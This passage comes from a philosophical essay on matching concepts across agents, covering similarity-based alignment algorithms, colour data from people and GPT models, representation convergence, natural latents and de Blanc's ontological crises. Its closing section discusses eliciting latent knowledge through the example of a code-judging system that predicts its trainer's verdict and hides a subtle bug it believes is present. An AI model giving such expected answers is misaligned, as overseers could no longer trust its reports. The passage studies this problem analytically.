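3. It subtracts 0.6 times the competition from 0.4 times the support. The result is −0.07 for cat–*Katze* and −0.14 for cat–*Hund*. A negative result lowers the strength by that proportion, so the two strengths fall from 0.5 to 0.46 and 0.43. A positive result would raise the strength by that proportion of its distance from 1.

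Both pairings lose strength at first, but the wrong one loses more. As the wrong pairings weaken, they compete less with the right ones, and by the fifth round all three right pairings are gaining strength. The right pairings end up close to 1 and the wrong ones close to 0.

Goldstone and Rogosky tested the program on random points and slightly displaced copies of them. When the displacement was 0.3 per cent, it found every correct pair in less than half of the trials with three concepts, 74 per cent of those with five and 92 per cent of those with fifteen. Larger systems were easier to match because each concept had more relations to distinguish it from the rest. But when the displacement was 0.6 per cent, the success rate for fifteen concepts fell to 17 per cent. Two people's similarity judgements probably differ by much more than these displacements.

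A little outside information makes the matching much more accurate. Without it, the program correctly paired 31 per cent of fifteen concepts at a displacement of 0.6 per cent. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave the program one correct pair. If this had helped with only that pair, the figure would have risen to at most 35.6 per cent. It rose far more, because each correct pair makes others easier to find.

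They present the program as an answer to another of Fodor's arguments. Fodor held that we can't use shared beliefs about George Washington to show that two people's concepts of him are similar, because we would first have to know which beliefs they share. ABSURDIST avoids this circle by using distances within each person's system. It still makes a smaller assumption, that both tables measure the same relation on the same scale. If the German speaker's numbers were all twice as large, her distance for *Katze–Hund* would look like the English speaker's for cat–shark. Correlations avoid the problem of scale, but they would still produce a best match if one table recorded how alike the animals are and the other how often they fight.

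The program can leave a concept unpaired, as when only Joan has a concept of a truffle and only John has a concept of a morel. It is less suited to cases where one concept corresponds to two. For instance, it would treat *mormor* and *farmor* as competing matches for "grandmother".

### Words, pictures and sounds

With real data, the best structural match may not be the right one. In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) built separate systems of concepts from text, images and sound recordings, based on how often things occur together in each. They then sampled up to 10,000 ways of pairing the concepts at each level of accuracy and checked whether more accurate pairings made the systems' tables of similarities between concepts correlate better.

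More accurate pairings tended to score higher, provided there were enough concepts. For text and images, the correlation between a pairing's accuracy and its score was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

Roads and Love call a wrong pairing "misleading" if it scores higher than the right one. Their measure of alignment strength is 1 if no wrong pairing is misleading and 0 if all of them are. For text and images it averaged 0.50 with 10 concepts, and adding sounds raised it to 0.61. With 59 concepts it was about 0.95. Even at 0.95, a very large number of pairings are misleading, since there are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to pair 59 concepts.

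In most of the analyses, people had already labelled the objects in the images, so both systems contained the same concepts from the start. Two agents who divide the world differently would not have this advantage.

The method also has trouble telling similar concepts apart. Swapping two concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered the score by an average of 1.31 per cent. Swapping two from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered it by only 0.16 per cent. Yet a gardener may assign a probability of 0.9 to "that is an apple tree" and 0.05 to "that is a pear tree". If we swap the two words, she will seem to differ by 0.85 from someone with exactly the same beliefs. Fodor and Lepore make the general point that similar concepts can still be different, using the example of someone comatose on their deathbed, whose state is similar to being dead but who isn't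 dead.

### Ninety-three colours

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), Kawakita and colleagues applied a more powerful method to colour. They had data from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who had rated from 0 to 7 how different the two colours in a pair looked. The pairs came from a set of 93 colours, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each group. They also asked two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the same pairs, identifying each colour by its web colour code.

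The method looks for a table Γ, in which Γᵢₖ is the weight for pairing colour i in one system with colour k in the other. It tries to minimise

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where D and D′ are the distances within each system and the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. The total is small if colours that are far apart in one system have partners that are far apart in the other. A search can get stuck in a solution that only looks best locally, so they ran it 500 times and kept the lowest total. They used the real identities of the colours only afterwards, to count the correct pairs. By chance, one colour in 93 would be correct, or 1.08 per cent.

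| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation, using the colours' identities | Colours matched correctly without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB, a standard formula for colour differences | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB, the red, green and blue values of a screen | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB's correlation is nearly as high as GPT-4's, but LAB matches only 4 colours correctly, while GPT-4 matches 85. Two systems can correlate highly because both put reds with reds and blues with blues, even if they arrange the colours within each group differently. Matching individual colours without labels requires the arrangements within groups to agree as well.

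GPT-4's success also bears on the old puzzle of whether your experience of red could be like someone else's experience of green. If the relations between colours were perfectly symmetrical, swapping red and green would fit as well as the true pairing. The match with GPT-4 suggests that the relations are asymmetrical enough to identify each colour. But the match doesn't show whether two people's experiences are alike, because GPT-4 produced the same pattern from text codes.

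We may still be able to translate what colour-blind people say despite the poor match. They can know that ripe tomatoes are red and rely on other people for difficult cases, as Burge's patient relied on his doctor for the meaning of "arthritis". If a colour-blind person gives "the car was red" a probability of 0.8 and a witness with typical vision gives it 0.6, they may well disagree about the same proposition, even though red relates differently to the other colours each of them sees.

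### Translating without a dictionary

Computer scientists have used the same idea to translate words. In 2017 Alexis Conneau and colleagues took lists of numbers representing English and Spanish words, like the ones Thompson and colleagues used, and learned a rotation that aligned the two sets. Their method used no dictionary, but for this pair of languages it worked about as well as methods that did.

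Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found in 2018 that the method almost completely failed for some other language pairs, such as English and Estonian. It also did badly when the texts in the two languages came from different kinds of sources. Starting from words with the same spelling in both languages made it much more reliable, just as one fixed pair helped ABSURDIST.

Later researchers moved from single words to whole texts. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the lists of numbers that different language models assign to passages of text, without showing their program any passage in both forms. In the best cases, the cosine similarity between the translation and the list the target model itself assigns was 0.92. The models differed in design and training data, but all had learned from what people write. The success is therefore less surprising, and it doesn't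 show how well the method would work for agents that had learned from different worlds.

### Are models converging?

If every capable agent ended up with the same relations between its concepts, it would be easy to match one agent's concepts to another's. Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI models are converging in this way. According to their "Platonic representation hypothesis", models that learn from different data, including images and text, approach a shared statistical picture of reality as they become more capable.

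Their main evidence was the overlap between an item's nearest neighbours in one model and its nearest neighbours in another. If two of the ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the overlap is 0.2. More capable language models overlapped more with image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16.

Larger models may also score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that making a network deeper or wider can raise its similarity scores. Depth matters partly because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 20-layer models give 400 comparisons, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. To correct for such effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer matched across the two models,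 recalculated the scores, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that models increasingly place the same items near each other, but do not converge on the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

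Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend, so models could still be converging in their overall arrangement. The evidence that models agree on which items are neighbours is currently stronger than the evidence that they agree on the overall arrangement.

Even strong convergence might have little to do with a common reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Untrained models with random parameters were more similar to one another than trained models were, so much of the similarity must come from their shared design. Trained models were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and the similarity was mostly in how they processed the question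 rather than in how they reached a decision. Two models can therefore represent a problem in much the same way and give different answers. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly warn neuroscientists that comparing patterns of similarity can lead to wrong conclusions about how brains and networks work.

### Matching concepts that differ in reference or belief

Two concepts can have the same relations to all their neighbours and still refer to different things. Goldstone and Rogosky discuss Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet that is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water" and connect the word with rain, thirst and washing, as we do. An algorithm that used these relations would pair their word with ours, but Putnam argued that the two words refer to different substances.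 If we give a probability of 0.99 to "water contains hydrogen" and a chemist on the other planet gives 0.01 to the matching sentence, we seem to disagree almost completely, though both of us may be right.

Goldstone and Rogosky accept this limit. Their program can pair Joan's concept of a mushroom with John's, but it can't determine what either concept refers to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger account of what fixes a representation's content.

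A match can also hide a difference in belief. Roads and Love imagine a system of words in which "fox" and "rabbit" have changed places. The best-scoring match would pair the word "fox" with pictures of rabbits. That is correct if the speaker uses "fox" for rabbits, but wrong if she means foxes and has been told that they eat grass and run away from rabbits. The algorithm always pairs the words as if she used "fox" for rabbits, because it chooses the pairing that makes the two systems most alike, so it has the same bias towards agreement as Davidson's principle of charity. Showing the speaker a fox and asking her what it is would help to tell the two cases apart, but that uses information from outside the two systems.

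Finally, a match covers only the relations used to make it. Suppose Ann and Bo hear that the winning total is now 16. Ann can work out the new winning triples, such as 1, 6 and 9. But no number belongs to more than three of them, whereas the centre of Bo's grid is on four lines, so none of the 362,880 ways of matching numbers to cells turns the new winning triples into Bo's lines. If Ann gives a probability of 0.7 to the first player winning under the new rule, Bo would have to learn to add to find out whether he agrees, because he can't translate the new game into his grid.

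## Conditions that guarantee a translation

Algorithms that match concepts by their relations pick the pairing with the best score, which can still be wrong. Guaranteeing a correct translation is hard even for two agents who predict exactly the same observations. They may explain those observations with different latent variables, and no further observation could favour one explanation over the other. A simple case of this occurs in psychology, in the study of test scores.

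### Rotating the factors

Two psychologists, Ruth and Omar, give students a set of tests. Ruth explains the scores by verbal ability, F₁, and mathematical ability, F₂. She takes these to be independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Omar explains the scores by

G₁ = (F₁ + F₂)/√2 and G₂ = (F₁ − F₂)/√2,

which he calls general ability and a leaning towards words. His factors are also independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and variance. If Ruth's formula for a vocabulary test is 3F₁ + F₂ plus random error, Omar's is 2.83G₁ + 1.41G₂ plus the same error. We can convert her formula for any other test in the same way, so the two psychologists always expect the same scores. Omar could also have rotated her factors by some angle other than 45 degrees, so infinitely many pairs of factors fit equally well.

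Omar's two factors together determine both of Ruth's, but neither of his alone determines either of hers. If Omar knows only that a student's general ability is 1, half the variance in her verbal ability remains. He is certain that her general ability is above average, but his credence that her verbal ability is above average should be 0.84.

This depends on Ruth's factors being normally distributed. If they had almost any other distribution, Omar's factors would not be independent, and someone with enough data could detect the dependence.

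In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) mention factor models in psychology as a case where we would like a rigorous reason to choose one set of concepts. They ask when one agent can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of another agent's, whatever latent variable he uses. Anyone who knew the value of his variable could then work out the value of hers.

### Mediation and redundancy

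Wentworth and Lorell consider two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and two agents who give the same probability to every combination of outcomes. They define two conditions on a latent variable.

- **Mediation.** Given the value of the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning one doesn't help to predict the other.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out the value of the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

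A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two distant regions of the gas. We can estimate the temperature precisely from either region, so temperature is redundant. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about one region from the motion of the molecules in the other, so temperature also mediates.

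A variable can easily meet one condition without the other. For example, a variable that records only whether the gas is above 20 degrees is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the two regions could still both be at 25 degrees or both at 90. The complete state of the left region mediates, because it leaves nothing about that region to predict. But it isn't redundant, because it can't be determined from the right region.

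### Why the translation has to exist

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent variable that mediates determines any that is redundant. In the exact case the proof is short. Because temperature is redundant, we can calculate it from the left region or from the right, and the two results always match. Now fix the value of whatever latent variable Omar uses to explain how the regions are related. Since it mediates, the regions are independent given that value, and so are the two results. But independent results can always match only if neither can vary. If each were 20 or 25 degrees with equal probability, for example, they would differ half the time. So each value of Omar's variable allows only one temperature. (*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an alternative proof that also covers approximate cases.)

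Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. They assume that Ruth's latent variable mediates, and that she wants a guarantee that any mediating variable Omar might use determines hers. Omar could use the complete state of either the left region or the right region, so each state must determine her variable on its own. Her variable is therefore redundant as well, which makes it a natural latent.

The conditions may guarantee a translation in only one direction. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which Alice thinks a list of numbers comes from rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Anything in the network that mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred must encode the die's bias, at least approximately, but it may encode other things too. The bias determines anything in the network that we can estimate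 from either hundred alone, which may be only part of the bias, such as how often the die lands on 1 or 2. The translation is one-to-one only if both latent variables are natural.

The guarantee doesn't remove the problem of rotated factors. If we split the tests into two halves, each long enough to measure both abilities well, Ruth's pair of factors and Omar's are both approximately natural. Each pair determines the other, and nothing favours her axes over his. To single out verbal ability, Ruth would need two sets of tests that depend on F₁ alone. Verbal ability would be approximately natural over those sets, and anything Omar used to explain how the sets are related would have to determine it. But if other tests depended only on F₁ + F₂, his general ability would be natural over them in the same way.

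### The error in a coin example

Few latent variables meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in each condition in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the mediation error is ε₁ and the redundancy error is ε₂, someone who knows the mediating variable has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant one.

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. She initially treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The median of each batch shows whether heads or tails was more common, and the two medians nearly always match unless the coin is almost fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. As a rough check, 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only for biases between 0.47 and 0.53.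 Those biases have 6 per cent of the prior probability, and one bit of uncertainty in 6 per cent of cases is 0.06 bits on average.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is 0. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. This is the uncertainty left when we are about 98 per cent sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. A direct calculation gives only about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose.

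These figures are averages, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. We could translate a belief about the bias into a belief about the median almost perfectly for a coin with a bias of 0.9, but knowing that a coin is fair doesn't help us predict the median.

### What the agents must already share

The theorem requires both agents to make the same predictions, so it guarantees a translation where they have no disagreement to measure. We can calculate a natural latent from X₁ alone, and both agents give the same probabilities to X₁, so they also give the same probabilities to the latent's values. If Ruth has a credence of 0.7 that the gas is above 20 degrees, so does Omar. The translation becomes useful when the agents receive different evidence. If Ruth reads a thermometer and Omar doesn't, her credence may rise to 0.99 while his stays at 0.7. They may also disagree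 about other parts of the world.

A natural latent always belongs to the agents' common language, because both can define it in terms of X₁. The theorem also shows that Omar's own explanation must contain the latent's information, even if he has never thought of that definition.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts will survive in later theories. This might work for Newton's "mass" at ordinary speeds, where we can find a body's mass by weighing it or pushing it and get the same result. Rest mass and relativistic mass both determine that result to many decimal places. But the theorem doesn't apply to very fast bodies, because Newton's theory and Einstein's predict different results for them. Those were the cases in which we couldn't choose between the two modern translations. Daniel C, a commenter on this work, raises a similar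 difficulty about water. We want to say that "water" stands for the same concept before and after the discovery that water is H₂O, but the discovery changed what people predict.

The agents must also divide their observations in the same way, which means they must already share a conceptual basis. Suppose four tiles form a square, each with a background colour and a symbol. The two tiles in a row always share a colour, the two tiles in a column always share a symbol, and the colours and symbols are otherwise random. Ruth treats the left and right columns as the two parts of the world. The row colours are then a natural latent for her, because each column shows both colours and the columns have nothing else in common. Omar treats the top and bottom rows as the two parts, so for him the column symbols are a natural latent. They make identical predictions and each has an exact natural latent,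 but her latent gives no information about his. A latent variable is therefore natural only relative to a division of the observations, unlike Lewis's natural properties, which were supposed to be natural whatever anyone observes.

A version of the theory for idealised reasoners who look for the shortest description of their data needs the same assumption. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a customer points to an unfamiliar drink and the bartender serves another of the same kind. If the drinks fall into kinds that share nothing with one another, the customer and the bartender will find the same kinds. But the paper assumes that both have already divided the scene into the same individual drinks, and calls this its "most egregious simplification".

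Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. Quine's linguist would still face much the same task.

### Tiny mixtures

Real agents rarely make exactly the same predictions, and agents with nearly the same predictions don't always have nearly the same natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample.

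A channel carries a message of a million random bits. Ruth thinks the output is a copy of the input, and Omar thinks it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the message's million bits. For Ruth, the message is a natural latent because we can read it at either end. For Omar, the two ends share almost no information, so his natural latent is empty. The two latents differ by a million bits, even though each meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

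It seems odd to say that Ruth and Omar nearly agree, since she is almost certain that the output will match the input and he is almost certain that it won't. The total variation distance between their predictions is almost 1, the maximum. The paper concedes that the two views seem very different intuitively and that another measure of closeness might be better, but it is reluctant to give up the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it fits so well with the rest of information theory. Some commenters didn't think the result was a fault. A short paper that decides between two theories of the brain may contain little information, but its readers should change the concepts they use.

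The authors also propose a standard way to construct a natural latent, which is to redraw each part of the data from its probabilities given the other parts. With this construction, Ruth and Omar still disagree about which values of the latent are likely, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. The authors later proved a bound for the general case, though they call it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of parts grows.

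Another repair is to test a latent against a range of opinions. According to *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, if a latent stays approximately natural when we change the weights in a mixture of distributions, it is approximately natural for each distribution. Neither latent in the channel example passes this test. If we give Ruth's and Omar's views equal weight, the output fails to reveal the message half the time, and the empty latent leaves about half a million shared bits unexplained. The test is a safeguard, but applying it requires knowing both agents' predictions.

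### How often natural latents exist

Exact natural latents are very rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of two people observing one random bit. If both always see the same bit, that bit is a natural latent. If noise replaces the second person's bit with a new random one 1 per cent of the time, the two observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but no exact natural latent remains. When the first person sees 0, the second may see 0 or 1, so any result that is certain to match must be the same whether the second person sees 0 or 1, and therefore carries no information.

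Normally distributed quantities, such as the psychologists' test scores, have the same problem. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows that if two of them have a correlation ρ strictly between 0 and 1, they have no informative exact natural latent. The simplest latent that mediates exactly has a redundancy error of

½ log₂(1 + ρ)

bits on each side. Here the error is the amount that the other observation would still tell us about the latent. For two sets of scores with a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.46 bits. More reliable tests make it slightly larger, because it rises towards half a bit as the correlation approaches 1. Only at exactly 1 does it drop to 0.

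We can reduce this error by leaving some of the correlation unexplained. With a correlation of 0.9, the best balance has a mediation error and a redundancy error of about 0.18 bits each, while the two sets of scores share about 1.2 bits. That may be good enough for a rough comparison. The biased die behaves similarly. A second run of rolls, as long as the first, adds about half a bit to what we know about the bias, but longer runs reveal more in total, so the half bit becomes a smaller fraction of what we know.

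None of this shows how many ordinary concepts are approximately natural. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that most everyday concepts, such as cars and trees, can be analysed as more complicated structures built from natural latents, but those structures had not yet been worked out. A reviewer of *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* noted that it contains no rigorous examples of the latents it describes and no proof that any exist.

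Wentworth and Lorell offer some indirect evidence. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. This is a good reason to think people share many concepts. But people also share a kind of brain, which could explain how babies learn words from so few examples even if few of those concepts were natural latents.

### Choosing the best approximate map

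*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) proposes a method for restating an agent's goals when the agent adopts a new model of the world but its goals still refer to states of the old one. The method looks for a map from the new model to the old one, and another map back. Either map may send one state to several states of the other model with different probabilities. The two models don't need to make the same predictions.

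He scores the maps by how well each model can stand in for the other. He translates a state of the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates that result back. The closer it is to the new model's own prediction, the better the score. The score also depends on how closely the two models agree about what the agent will sense, and he makes both comparisons in the other direction too.

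In de Blanc's example, an agent believes its corridor has four cells and then discovers that it has five. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. De Blanc's program started from random maps between the two corridors and improved them step by step. The best map from ten runs sent each end of the longer corridor to the same end of the shorter one. It sent the second cell to the second and the fourth to the third, and it split the middle cell between the second and third with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. An agent whose goal was to stand at the right end would therefore keep that goal.

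We can use the same map to compare credences. Ruth believes in five cells, and gives 0.6 to being in the middle cell and 0.4 to being in the fourth. The map translates this into a credence of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.496, or about 0.70, in Omar's third cell. If we didn't know how to divide the middle cell, the translated credence could be anything from 0.4 to 1, so the exact figure comes from the translator, as it did with the dollar trader's prices.

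De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the four-cell corridor, where the two inner cells come back as themselves about 85 per cent of the time, but overstated for the five-cell corridor, where the middle cell does so only 28 per cent of the time and otherwise nearly always becomes one of its neighbours.

More than one map can be best. De Blanc's program stopped at several maps that it couldn't improve by small changes. This shows only that the search was difficult, since one of those maps could still have been better than the rest. But symmetry can produce real ties. In the corridor, the agent can tell left from right by its senses and movements. If it could sense only whether it was at an end, and always moved at random, we could swap left and right in any map without changing the map's score. Any best map that distinguished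 the ends would then tie with its mirror image, and the agent wouldn't know which end to aim for. Ann and Bo had the same problem with the corners of their grid.

Two finite models always have at least one best map between them, even if it is a poor one. Finding a best map is therefore no evidence that the models have much in common, and we would need to look at its score to judge that. De Blanc also assumes that both models use the same actions and sense readings, so this method too starts from a shared basis.

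### Honest answers and expected answers

A translation helps us compare beliefs only if we can find out what the other agent believes. For AI systems, researchers call this eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its trainers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct. An engineer marks its answers during training and never makes a mistake. The system can get full marks either by reporting its own best guess about the code or by predicting what the engineer would say.

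The two policies give the same answers until the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. If the system assigns a probability of 0.95 to such a bug, its honest answer is "incorrect", but if it predicts the engineer's answer instead, it will answer "correct". Anyone who took the second answer for the system's belief would wrongly conclude that it agreed with her.

Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback can't guarantee the honest policy, even if it is always correct, when the training method doesn't distinguish between systems that perform equally well. The result doesn't cover methods that favour honest systems on other grounds, such as how they work inside. Even an honest answer, as they define it, gives only the value the system considers most likely, so "correct" could stand for a credence of 0.51 or 0.99.

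The proof also assumes that the trainers and the system use the same variables, and that each variable has a unique name in their shared language. Friedl and colleagues list this as a limitation, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable with no counterpart in one's own model of the world. The Spanish speaker who believes that no mammal lays eggs faces this problem when someone asks her whether an animal is a platypus. She can honestly deny that it is a mammal that lays eggs, but her denial doesn't express a belief about platypuses.
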